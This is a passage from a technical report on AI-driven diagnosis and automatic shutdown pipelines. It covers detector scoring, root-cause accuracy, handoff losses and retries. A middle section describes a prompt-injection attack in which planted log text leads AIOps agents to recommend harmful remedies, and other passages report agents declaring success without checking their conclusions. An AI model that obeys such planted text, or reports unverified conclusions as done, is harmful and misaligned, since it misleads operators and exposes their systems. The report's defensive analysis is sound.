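Marking a missing value as missing avoids both mistakes, but the operator then has to decide in advance, for each measurement, whether the machine should stop or keep running when the value is unknown. That choice depends on how much harm a false shutdown and a missed shutdown would each do.

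### Why published detector scores can mislead

An operator choosing a detector will probably look at published test results, many of which use a scoring rule called point adjustment. Under this rule, a detector that flags any one reading within an anomaly gets credit for every reading in it.

Suppose a test contains 100 readings, one per minute, and a fault lasts from minute 41 to minute 60. The detector flags minute 58 and four healthy readings. Precision is the share of flagged readings that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

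| Scoring | Correct flags | False flags | Missed readings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by reading | 1 | 4 | 19 | 20% | 5% | 0.08 |
| With point adjustment | 20 | 4 | 0 | 83% | 100% | 0.91 |

The same five flags score 0.08 when each reading is scored separately and 0.91 with the adjustment. The adjusted score is so much higher because it counts the fault as 20 successes and each false alarm as only one mistake, even though just one of the five alarms the operator receives is real. The adjustment has a sensible purpose, since an operator needs only one alarm per fault and reading-by-reading scoring lowers a detector's score for not repeating it. But the adjusted score also doesn't account for delay, so an alarm in the eighteenth minute of a twenty-minute fault gets full credit, although the bearing may have seized by then.

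Point adjustment inflates scores even more when anomalies are long, because a detector that flags readings at random will probably flag at least one reading in a long anomaly. If it flags 5 per cent of all readings, it has a 64 per cent chance of hitting an anomaly of 20 readings at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a 99.4 per cent chance for an anomaly of 100 readings. Siwon Kim and colleagues confirmed the problem on standard test data in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022). They found that random scores could beat published detectors under point adjustment, and that an untrained neural network did about as well as those detectors when the adjustment was removed. Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of its readings.

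More useful figures for a shutdown pipeline would be the number of false alarms per machine per month, the share of faults detected in time to act, and the delay before each alarm.

### What an attacker can do with telemetry

An attacker who can write to telemetry can deliberately cause the same failures that so far have been described as accidents. Faking a fault may trigger a shutdown, and replaying an hour of normal readings may hide a real fault. If a language model reads the telemetry, the attacker can also plant text that the model treats as an instruction or a finding.

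Altering sensor values usually requires access to the system. Pasquini and colleagues point out that earlier studies of attacks on automated network defences assumed the attacker already had such access. Planting text in a log can be much easier, because many web applications log part of what visitors send them, which lets any visitor write to the log.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could steer an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs cloud software. Their attacker has access only to the target's public interface and does not know which model or monitoring tools the target uses. The attacker probes the interface to find out what software is running. An automated tool then sends faulty requests, so that the application logs errors containing the attacker's text. This text gives a believable but false cause for the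 errors and suggests a harmful remedy. The errors also trigger an alert, which starts the agent. The agent reads the planted text while searching the logs, and if it recommends the remedy and someone carries it out, the system is open to attack.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies: adding a malicious source of software, going back to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent produced the attacker's remedy in 90 per cent of the 180 trials. The rate was lowest, at 82 per cent, for a hotel-booking application in which the planted text could appear only inside web addresses, which garbled it.

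The wording of the planted text made a large difference. Ten standard prompt injections, which openly tell a model to abandon its task, all failed when used in its place, even against the configuration that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. A false diagnosis worked much better because the agent was looking for a diagnosis. The agents also tended to add true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software, and these made the false cause more convincing to anyone reviewing the recommendation.

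The experiment's 90 per cent figure is limited evidence about shutdown pipelines. The applications had no real fault, so no true cause competed with the planted one. The researchers counted a trial as successful when the agent's answer matched the attacker's remedy, whether or not anything carried it out. None of the remedies was a shutdown, though a false diagnosis could lead an agent to recommend one in the same way. A different language model judged whether the answers matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The two models tested are far behind current ones, and the attack succeeded less often against the newer one, at 84 per cent compared with 96. Current models may resist much better, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one attempt to work.

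Planted text can also sit outside the system until a lookup brings it in. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in security operations centres, the teams and tools that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. These centres often look up suspicious internet addresses in shared databases. An attacker can submit an entry to a public database with an instruction hidden in its description, and the instruction reaches the model when an unrelated event triggers a lookup.

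### Automatic responses as a means of denial of service

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users, normally by overloading it. Automatic shutdown gives attackers an easier method, because they only have to make the system look faulty and the pipeline will shut it down. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, more than 100 web errors within a minute set off the alert, and the attacker's own faulty requests were enough to trigger it. If the pipeline had responded by taking the server offline, the attacker could have caused an outage without having to mislead a language model.

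The false-alarm rates in the compressor example hold only when nobody is trying to fool the detector. An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can raise the probability of a false alarm to nearly 1 on any healthy machine they choose, so the expected-cost calculation no longer applies. Spare servers help only until the attacker targets them too, which is one reason to limit how many shutdowns a pipeline can carry out by itself.

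Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) warn in *SOCpilot*, a study of incident-response plans drafted by language models, that isolating a production machine without approval can interrupt business, while a delay can leave an intruder active. An attacker can exploit this dilemma by triggering false alarms until the operators raise the alarm threshold or switch off the automatic response, and then starting the real attack.

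### Defences and their limits

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to, which means treating it as untrusted data.

 The work, which appeared in 2026, bases this on the attack by Pasquini and colleagues.

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. Before deployment, a tool sends a unique marker word through every public entry point of the application and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the word appears. The tool then builds a template for each record that contains such a field. During operation, it masks those fields and leaves the rest, such as the time and the error code, intact. The team reports that this blocked the attacks without impairing the agent's normal work, since diagnosis seldom depends on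 what a user typed.

Masking text protects only the entry points that the search found, and the paper recommends checking the automatically written templates by hand. A new release can add a log message that no template covers. Masking also leaves the number of errors unchanged, so an attacker can still set off the alert. When a particular user input does crash the application, masking hides useful evidence.

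Gazani and colleagues combine a filter for known attack patterns with a language model that checks both the incoming alert and its own reply. They acknowledge that fixed patterns miss cleverly disguised text and that a model's judgement can fail. The final check prevents the model from running arbitrary commands by limiting it to four actions: blocking an internet address, deleting a file, killing a process or doing nothing. It offers less protection against denial of service, because an attacker who wants a process killed only has to get the model to choose an allowed action.

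Another defence is to separate instructions from evidence, for example by marking all telemetry as data that the model must never obey. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) conclude that cleaning the input and separating it from instructions help but are not yet reliable. They advise operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to check its output before anything executes it. Even perfect separation would not stop the kind of false diagnosis that Pasquini and colleagues planted, because the planted text is false evidence and the agent has to weigh evidence to do its job. Three prompt-injection detectors consistently failed to catch the planted text.

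To detect false evidence, a pipeline has to check it against a channel that the attacker does not control. An outsider who can fill a web server's log with errors usually cannot change the result of a test purchase made from a separate machine, or the temperature of a compressor bearing. An attacker who controls one of two channels can cause a shutdown at will if either channel is enough to trigger it (a one-of-two rule), or prevent one by keeping that channel quiet if both must agree (a two-of-two rule).

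A two-of-three vote prevents an attacker who controls one channel from forcing or blocking a shutdown at will, but the attacker can still make either error more likely. With the compressor detector's error rates and independent errors, if the attacker makes one channel call for a shutdown, either of the other two can trigger one, and the false-shutdown rate rises from 0.03 to 1.99 per cent. If the attacker silences one channel, both of the others must call for a shutdown, and the share of missed faults rises from 0.73 to 9.75 per cent. These figures assume that the attacker controls only one channel. If all three sensors report through the same network gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway controls all three channels.

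## How often does the diagnosis stage name the wrong cause?

A diagnosis can be wrong even when the telemetry is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent language models on cloud incidents. The best model ranked the wrong component first in about one case in eight, and the weakest in about two in five. Models do worse on ORCA-Bench, a harder benchmark. Traversal, a company that helped build it, reports in a summary also titled *ORCA-Bench* that the best models find the right cause only 25 per cent of the time.

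### How root-cause analysis works

Root-cause analysis means working out which condition produced the symptoms. An investigator gathers evidence, lists the causes that could explain it and looks for an observation that would distinguish between them. The investigation stops when one cause is likely enough to act on, or when no available observation can settle the question.

The third step is the easiest to neglect. Suppose that, among alarms like the compressor's, loose sensor mounts are four times as common as failing bearings, so the odds of a failing bearing are 1 to 4. Both causes produce high readings, so more readings from the same sensor won't change those odds, but a reading from a second sensor on a separate mount will. Suppose the second sensor reads high 90 per cent of the time when the bearing is failing, but only 5 per cent of the time when the first sensor's mount is loose.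 A high reading then multiplies the odds by 18 (0.9 / 0.05), which makes a failing bearing 82 per cent likely. A normal reading multiplies them by about 0.1 (0.1 / 0.95), which lowers the probability to below 3 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that a diagnosis system keep several hypotheses open and record the evidence for and against each one, along with the symptoms it fails to explain. They also warn that components with more sensors can look more suspicious because they produce more evidence, so the system should record which observations are missing.

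### Why the loudest component is often a victim

Bi and colleagues traced one incident, a fault that engineers had introduced into an online shop as a drill. The shop consisted of microservices, small programs that run separately and call one another. The routing entry for the inventory service no longer pointed to any running copy of it, so the shopping-cart service could not connect. The cart service's error rate rose from 1.7 to 32.5 per cent, and its logs filled with refused connections. The inventory service reported no errors, and its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

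A pipeline that stopped the component with the most errors would have stopped the cart component. That would have blocked the requests cart could still handle, and inventory would still have been unreachable.

Several diagnosis methods missed the real cause. Two statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen unusually far, so they ranked inventory's falling request count second to last among 373 measurements. mABC, a system in which language models with set roles trace the calls between services and vote, inspected only the calls that each service received. It stopped at cart because inventory was no longer receiving calls. Flow-of-Action, an agent that follows written procedures, chose a procedure that did not include checking logs and also named cart as the cause.

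The same language model found the cause when it could write its own database queries. It counted failed calls and, like the methods that failed, started with the component that stood out most, cart. But it then searched cart's logs for the reason and found that inventory's address was refusing connections. A check of inventory's traffic showed that its requests had stopped.

### What current models score

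In their main comparison, Bi and colleagues used 90 incidents from eight public datasets to measure how often a method's first answer was a true root cause. A random choice would have been right 5.5 per cent of the time. They tested three simple ways of using a model: a single call with prepared evidence, an agent that queries a database, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs.

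| Model | Single call | Database queries | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not tested | 86.7% |

MiMo's scores are low partly because it left some cases unanswered. The budget was too small to test Anthropic's Opus and Fable models or Google's Argon. Giving Luna and Sol more time to reason raised their scores by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and they took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

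Accuracy also depended on how precisely the answer had to identify the target. Averaged over the two cheaper models that ran it, Codex was right in 81 per cent of cases where the cause was a service, 73 per cent where it was one running copy of a service, and 64 per cent where it was a machine. The last figure is rough because there were only 11 machine cases. To switch off a faulty server, a pipeline needs a diagnosis that identifies the server, not just the affected service.

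These scores are probably higher than an operator would see in practice. Bi and colleagues screened 542 incidents and rejected 194, including incidents with several faults at once, with no visible evidence of the fault, or in which the system was misbehaving beforehand. The screening makes the comparison fairer, but an operator has to diagnose these incidents too.

ORCA-bench has 1,079 on-call tasks in a live system of 19 microservices with 50 gigabytes of telemetry. Models had a low success rate, and Traversal reports that they named an implausible cause in up to 40 per cent of incidents. The benchmark appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Zhao and colleagues note that it uses a single test system and that giving agents access to the source code changed every measure. The gap between 25 and 87 per cent therefore reflects differences in tasks, scoring and available evidence as well as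 in models, and neither figure can replace a test on the operator's own incidents.

### How weaker and stronger models fail

A success rate doesn't show why a diagnosis failed. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures into 14 patterns in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor communication between agents or with their environment, and inadequate checking of the result. Researchers derived it from more than 1,600 records of agent runs.

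*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks. Three models had to diagnose faults in cloud software. Each model gave at most three to five answers, and recall here is the share of true causes that appeared among them.

| Model | Mean recall | Failure patterns per failed run | Runs that lost the conversation history |
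|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

The weaker models often failed to manage the investigation. In 92 per cent of its failed runs, Kimi-K2 stated one next step and then did something else. It also tended to stop just before finding the answer or to continue in a loop. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it abandoned the incident, often to debug its own scripts after a minor error. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes failed to keep track of the alerts it was supposed to explain.

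Gemini-3-Flash usually investigated coherently but declared success without checking its conclusion, and it did this much more often in failed runs than in successful ones. This failure is harder for an approver to notice because a coherent investigation with one missing check looks much like a sound one. Sebin and colleagues recommend that a program outside the model require hard evidence, such as a cleared alert, before a run can end. Their article lists poor verification among both the fatal failures and the survivable ones, so it doesn't establish how much such a check would help. The three models are also well behind the current best.

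Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found similar problems in 5,000 diagnostic runs. In failed runs, agents ignored evidence, misread it or drew conclusions without any. One agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its measurements, then went back to the symptom and named the affected service as the cause. The researchers then added one check that ties claims to evidence and another that tests the conclusion. Together, the checks raised the share of correct first answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the system.

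Lu and colleagues report that the mix of failures depended more on the program around the model than on the model itself. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) likewise describes an experiment with five models in which the most common failures appeared in both weak and strong models. Bi and colleagues' scores show that better models make fewer mistakes, but an operator who upgrades the model can still expect some of the same kinds of mistakes.

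### When the right answer comes from the wrong path

A model can also name the right service without correctly tracing how the fault spread, and scoring only the final answer misses this error. OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 cases, labels the steps by which each fault spread. Zhao and colleagues report that models named a correct service in 76.0 per cent of cases, but only 61.5 per cent when the answer also had to follow a verified causal path. If both figures cover the same cases, about one correct answer in five lacked such a path. Models found the complete set of causes in only 20.7 per cent of cases.

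*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases and found a larger gap between naming the right cause and confirming it. In about 30 per cent of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study that found a similar problem in coding agents. Depending on the model, between 0.5 and 23.2 per cent of the runs that passed their tests had reached a correct fix through a chaotic or unverified process.

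A diagnosis that names the right service for the wrong reason may be good enough for an engineer who wants to know where to look first. It is more dangerous when the next stage uses it to choose an action, because the right action depends on what went wrong as well as where. In the shop incident, a model that wrongly diagnosed a crash in the inventory service would have received full marks under Bi and colleagues' scoring for naming the right service. The natural response to a crash is to restart the service, but that would not have repaired the routing entry.

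A model that names the right cause by luck may also be wrong about the next incident. If one service causes 60 per cent of incidents, a model that always blames it will score 60 per cent and be wrong about every incident that starts elsewhere. Published tests have this weakness. Bi and colleagues mention audits in which simple rules, or guesses made without any telemetry, scored well on some benchmarks. Someone who reads only the answers can't distinguish such a model from one that investigates, and the supporting evidence may not be passed on to the approval stage.

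The diagnosis stage can also miss one of several causes. If a bad release and a failing disk together slow a database, and the model identifies only the disk, the pipeline may shut down a server while the release keeps causing problems elsewhere.

### Correlation, old runbooks and past mistakes

*Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) is a talk that draws on the speaker's experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. According to its published description, language models are superhuman at reading logs and traces but still weak at telling causation from correlation. If a company releases new software every ten minutes, for example, any failure will follow some release by less than ten minutes, so the timing alone is almost no evidence that the release caused it. Undoing the release on one server and comparing that server with the others would give much better evidence.

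Methods designed to infer causes from data also often name the wrong cause. In Bi and colleagues' tests, three such methods ranked the right component first in 6 to 19 per cent of cases, while a simple measure of how far each reading had risen did so in 39 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report that no causal method works best everywhere and that success on synthetic data transfers poorly to real systems.

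Runbooks, the written procedures that engineers follow for known types of incident, can help a model avoid some of these mistakes. In an earlier test that Zhao and colleagues cite, Flow-of-Action found the faulty component 64 per cent of the time with written procedures, compared with 35.5 per cent for an agent without them. In Bi and colleagues' test, however, Flow-of-Action averaged 53 per cent on three mid-priced models, while even the single call with prepared evidence averaged 65 per cent. Newer models may need less guidance, but Flow-of-Action was also at a disadvantage because Bi and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description and withheld the type of fault, which the original system used to choose a procedure. They suggest offering procedures as optional advice that the model can ignore when they don't fit.

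A runbook can also become outdated. Suppose it says to restart the standby database whenever copying falls behind, but engineers have since made that machine the main database. A model that retrieves the runbook may diagnose the delay correctly and still recommend a restart that causes an outage. Zhao and colleagues therefore want each procedure to state which software versions it covers, who owns it, what conditions it assumes and when someone last checked it.

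An incorrect diagnosis in the records can later serve as evidence for another. Suppose a plant has had ten alarms with the same compressor vibration pattern. Failing bearings caused seven of them and loose mounts caused three, but the pipeline recorded those three as failing bearings too. A model that searches the records will find ten bearing failures. If it then misdiagnoses the next loose mount the same way, the records will show eleven bearing failures, four of them wrong.

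A wrong diagnosis can be recorded as correct when a fix appears to work. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new payment release that keeps filling memory. Restarting the software empties the memory and speeds up payments for a while, but only going back to the previous release removes the cause. A record made soon after the restart might list the problem as solved. The remedy is to store a diagnosis as fact only after somebody has verified it, for instance by opening a compressor and inspecting its bearing. According to Zhao and colleagues, none of the agent memory systems they reviewed reliably removes outdated entries or waits for a verified outcome.

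### When should the diagnosis stage abstain?

A diagnosis model can abstain by reporting that the evidence doesn't establish the cause and passing the case to a person. Many tests discourage this. Bi and colleagues scored an unanswered case as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing could never lower a model's score. That scoring is reasonable for comparing diagnostic skill, but in a shutdown pipeline a wrong answer can stop a healthy machine.

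Separating wrong diagnoses from failures to name any cause can change which system looks better. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) compared an agent that could look up further information with a simpler system that retrieved similar past incidents. The agent was correct less often, but in 66 per cent of its incorrect answers it reported that it lacked the information to name a cause, compared with 18 per cent for the simpler system. The models are now old, but the lesson about scoring still holds. An operator who counts only correct answers would choose the simpler system, even if its errors were more likely to trigger a false shutdown.

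False alarms make abstention even more important, because a model that always names a component would reject none of them. Nearly all the alarms that reached the compressor's diagnosis model were false, but every case in Bi and colleagues' test contained a real fault. The score of 87 per cent therefore doesn't show how often a model will name a cause when nothing is wrong.

Sending every case to a person avoids acting on the model's mistakes, but it takes time and people make mistakes too. Suppose the model misdiagnoses 15 out of 100 incidents, acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $5,000, and an investigation by a person costs $500, including the delay. Acting on every diagnosis would cost $75,000, and having people investigate every incident would cost $50,000 if they were never wrong.

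Suppose the model's confidence separates 70 easy cases, which it gets right 97 per cent of the time, from 30 hard ones, which it gets right 57 per cent of the time. Acting on the easy cases would cost $10,500 and sending the hard ones to people would cost $15,000, a total of $25,500. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy and the model abstained on 30 cases at random, the total would be $67,500, more than it would cost to send every case to people.

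If people also got one case in ten wrong, each case sent to them would cost $1,000 on average. Sending them every case would cost $100,000, more than acting on every diagnosis, while abstaining on the hard cases would cost $40,500. Abstaining on the hard cases would cost more if people made most of their mistakes on them.

An operator could also run the diagnosis several times and abstain when the answers differ, since a model's stated confidence may not separate easy cases from hard ones. In Bi and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna was right in some runs and wrong in others on about a third of cases, so disagreement between runs would be a useful warning. GPT-6.1 Sol was inconsistent on only 7 to 8 per cent of cases. Its average scores imply that it was wrong in all three runs on about one case in ten, and repetition would expose those errors only if the wrong answers differed.

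Operators also need to measure how often a model abstains, because it can look more accurate by answering only easy cases. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the number of eligible cases alongside the number attempted, and giving credit to a model that identifies the missing evidence and proposes a safe way to get it. For the compressor, the supervisor could act within a minute on "cannot distinguish a failing bearing from a loose mount; check the second sensor". If the output were only "cause unknown", the supervisor would still have the whole investigation to do while the bearing may be getting worse.

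## What is lost when one stage hands over to the next?

A diagnosis model may correctly report that it can't distinguish a failing bearing from a loose sensor mount, but this helps only if the report reaches the supervisor intact. The message one stage hands over is usually much shorter than the evidence behind it, and the next stage often receives nothing else. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent splits an investigation among several workers. If a worker doesn't pass a finding to the component that writes the verdict, the verdict won't reflect it.

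### Lost uncertainty, force and sources

Suppose the diagnosis model writes "possible bearing wear, loose mount not ruled out", and another model shortens this to "bearing failure, compressor 4" for the supervisor's screen. The shorter version names the same machine and part but omits the doubt. In the earlier calculation, only 8.3 per cent of the faults that the diagnosis model confirmed were real, and a shutdown was worth its cost only if that share was above 9.1 per cent. A supervisor who reads "bearing failure" cannot tell that the decision is so close.

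*Facts Without Rules* (2026) measures how much of a message survives when a model rewrites it for the next agent. Working facts survived better than hedges and statements of who is responsible for what. GPT-5-mini preserved 99.4 per cent of the facts and 95.4 per cent of these qualifiers, while DeepSeek-R1 preserved 98.0 and 88.0 per cent. If three handoffs each preserved 88 per cent of the qualifiers, only 68 per cent would be left. Repeated summarising may lose even more. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked out rules and passed on notes about them. All six models lost knowledge at the handoff, mostly when an agent summarised an earlier summary instead of the evidence.

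A handoff can also weaken a requirement without removing it from the message. "Do not stop the compressor until someone has read the second sensor" might become "the second sensor may be worth checking". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests this with safety conditions that should block an action. The agents recognised these conditions when they had the full context, but the handoff could weaken them. Authorisation checks sharply reduced forbidden actions but left the messages just as degraded, so an operator who counts only forbidden actions would not notice the weakened conditions.

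If the message omits the source of a claim, the supervisor can't tell whether a technician saw the bearing wear or a model inferred it from one sensor. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that after several rewordings, it becomes hard to tell whether an earlier or a later agent introduced a claim. If the alarm, the diagnosis and the recommendation all mention the wear, the supervisor may also mistake the three mentions for three pieces of evidence.

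### Mismatched units, identifiers and words

If a sensor measures a dangerous compressor vibration of 0.2 inches per second (about 5 millimetres per second) but sends only "0.2", a diagnosis model that interprets the number as millimetres will treat the compressor as almost still, and the pipeline will miss the fault. If the model instead interprets a normal reading of 3 millimetres per second as 3 inches per second, or about 76 millimetres per second, it may recommend an unnecessary shutdown.

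Two stages can also use the same identifier for different machines. Suppose the maintenance database numbers the compressors from one and the control system numbers them from zero. If compressor 4 in the database is faulty, a command to the control system to stop number 4 stops the healthy machine next to it. This is both a false shutdown and a missed shutdown, but the log records a successful stop of number 4.

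Badly formatted messages are easier to catch, because the next component can't read them. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38 per cent of task failures in IBM's agent system CUGA to such parsing problems, such as a missing field. In a shutdown pipeline, an unreadable command could cause a missed shutdown, but software can at least raise an error. A number in the wrong unit passes any check of format alone. One tool in *AgentFixer* compares a model's output with its input to find details the model changed or cut. It could catch an altered compressor number, but not a unit that was missing from the input.

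Two stages can use the same word to mean different things. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example from a power cut in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent managing the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but can't yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean that the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout.

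### State that changes between the check and the action

Suppose the pipeline checks at 10:00 that the reactor is between batches, so stopping the compressor would do little harm. Operators start a new batch at 10:15, and the supervisor approves the stop at 10:20. The check was correct when it was made and the approval was reasonable, but the stop will now destroy the new batch.

Computer scientists call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to AI agents that read something in one step and assume in a later step that it hasn't changed. Language models lengthen the delay between these steps because they take time to reason. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies agents that use web browsers, the delay between looking at a page and acting on it can last seconds or longer. Waiting for a person's approval can take much longer.

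The obvious remedy is to check again just before acting, but the check has to cover the right facts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking whether a record has changed at all and checking whether the relevant facts have changed. If a technician adds a note to the compressor's file, the first kind of check blocks a justified shutdown. The second kind checks only whether the reactor is still between batches, so it blocks fewer justified actions, but somebody has to list the relevant facts in advance and may forget one.

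The control system should also perform the check and the stop in a single step. If a separate program checks the reactor and then sends the command, a batch can still start between the two.

### A retry that looks like a new request

Suppose the pipeline stops the compressor, but a network fault blocks the confirmation. In the second minute, the supervisor finds the loose mount and restarts the machine in time to save the batch. The pipeline is still waiting for confirmation, so it sends the stop command again. The control system treats this as a new request and stops a healthy compressor, this time with nobody watching.

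One of the rules for agents in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) is that a missing confirmation doesn't mean a command failed. Before repeating an action, the agent has to find out whether the earlier attempt took effect. If it can't confirm that an irreversible action failed, it has to ask a person or report the outcome as uncertain.

Engineers usually prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at one action. The receiving system acts at most once on each key, so it would have ignored the repeated command. The method in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time. If a language model rewrites the request for each attempt, the new wording may not match a key derived from the original,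 as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes. Software should therefore store the key from the first attempt and reuse it.

Leaving the choice of key to a model can be risky. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time.

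### How an early error becomes harder to find

An error that survives one handoff may become harder to recognise at the next, because later stages build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this in a pipeline of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer could not consult the filings.

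After the researcher's step, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing money amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's example, the program changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent annual rise from the wrong figure, the writer blames supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves a well-structured analysis. In the compressor pipeline, a wrong reading could similarly become "vibration up 40 per cent since Monday", then "progressive bearing wear", and finally an approved shutdown.

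Singh and Pawar looked for the errors after every stage. They asked GPT-4o whether any claims looked suspicious, without giving it the correct figures, and used a simple program to compare the numbers with reference answers.

| Output examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
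| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came when the analyst replaced figures with calculated results. A reader can compare "$71.2 billion" directly with a filing, but checking "up 8.3 per cent" requires the figures for both years. In the final report, neither method found 82 of the errors (23.7 per cent).

Some of this decline may be harmless, because a detector can't find a figure that the writer has left out. In a later test without checks, about 39 per cent of the errors had dropped out of the report by the end. In Singh and Pawar's own results, the two methods together found 97.7 per cent of the errors at the first stage, although they claim that every error was detectable there.

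A more capable judge caught more of the errors in the researcher's output, but not all of them. The best of the other models tested, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0 per cent. All four did better on percentages than on amounts of money, probably because a wrong amount can still look plausible. A wrong vibration reading of 4.2 millimetres per second can also look plausible, and reasoning cannot show that it is wrong without another measurement.

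### What checks at the handoffs achieved

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions: with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. Every check compared the numbers with reference answers. The checks at handoffs also gave the next agent a correction.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
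|---|---|---|---|
| Errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checks at every handoff clearly reduced errors, but the comparison with the check at the end is unfair. No agent came after that check to correct the errors it flagged, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived. A final check that can refuse a shutdown command would be much more useful.

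The three checks added about 0.9 seconds in total, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. They lowered the quality score mainly because, in 87 cases, the next agent failed to carry over the correction and left a gap. The score measured only whether a report was internally consistent, so a fluent report about a wrong figure could still score well.

To predict how many errors survive, Singh and Pawar use a Markov model, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact, then becomes a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. The three checks detected 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the errors, so the model takes the chances of escaping them to be 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent:

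P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to errors that the checks missed because a number had been rounded or converted to another unit. Their results suggest a more basic problem. The multiplication is based on the assumption that the checks are independent, but the later checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged. All three caught 76.9 per cent of errors, only 1.5 points more than the first alone. The other 23.1 per cent escaped every check, more than twice the share that the model predicts. The survival rate was lower than 23.1 per cent because some uncaught errors dropped out of the text.

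The first check flagged the most errors, but 70.2 per cent of them were still in the analyst's output afterwards. The share fell to 24.6 per cent after the second check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the first check is worth more than the other two combined, but the later checks may have mattered because agents had ignored the first correction. Testing each check alone would show how much it contributed.

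The 89.3 per cent figure also makes errors in prose look harder to catch than they are, because it is a share of all 346 errors, most of which were gone before the third check ran. That check flagged 10.7 per cent of the original errors when 24.6 per cent remained, so it may have caught more than two-fifths of those left.

The models in this study are well behind current ones, and the experiment covers only financial reports and a chain without branches. A much greater limitation for a shutdown pipeline is that the checks used reference answers, because a plant has none for whether a bearing is failing. Software can confirm that a reading in the message matches the stored one, but if the sensor mount is loose, both are wrong.

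### Contradicting evidence that agents leave unused

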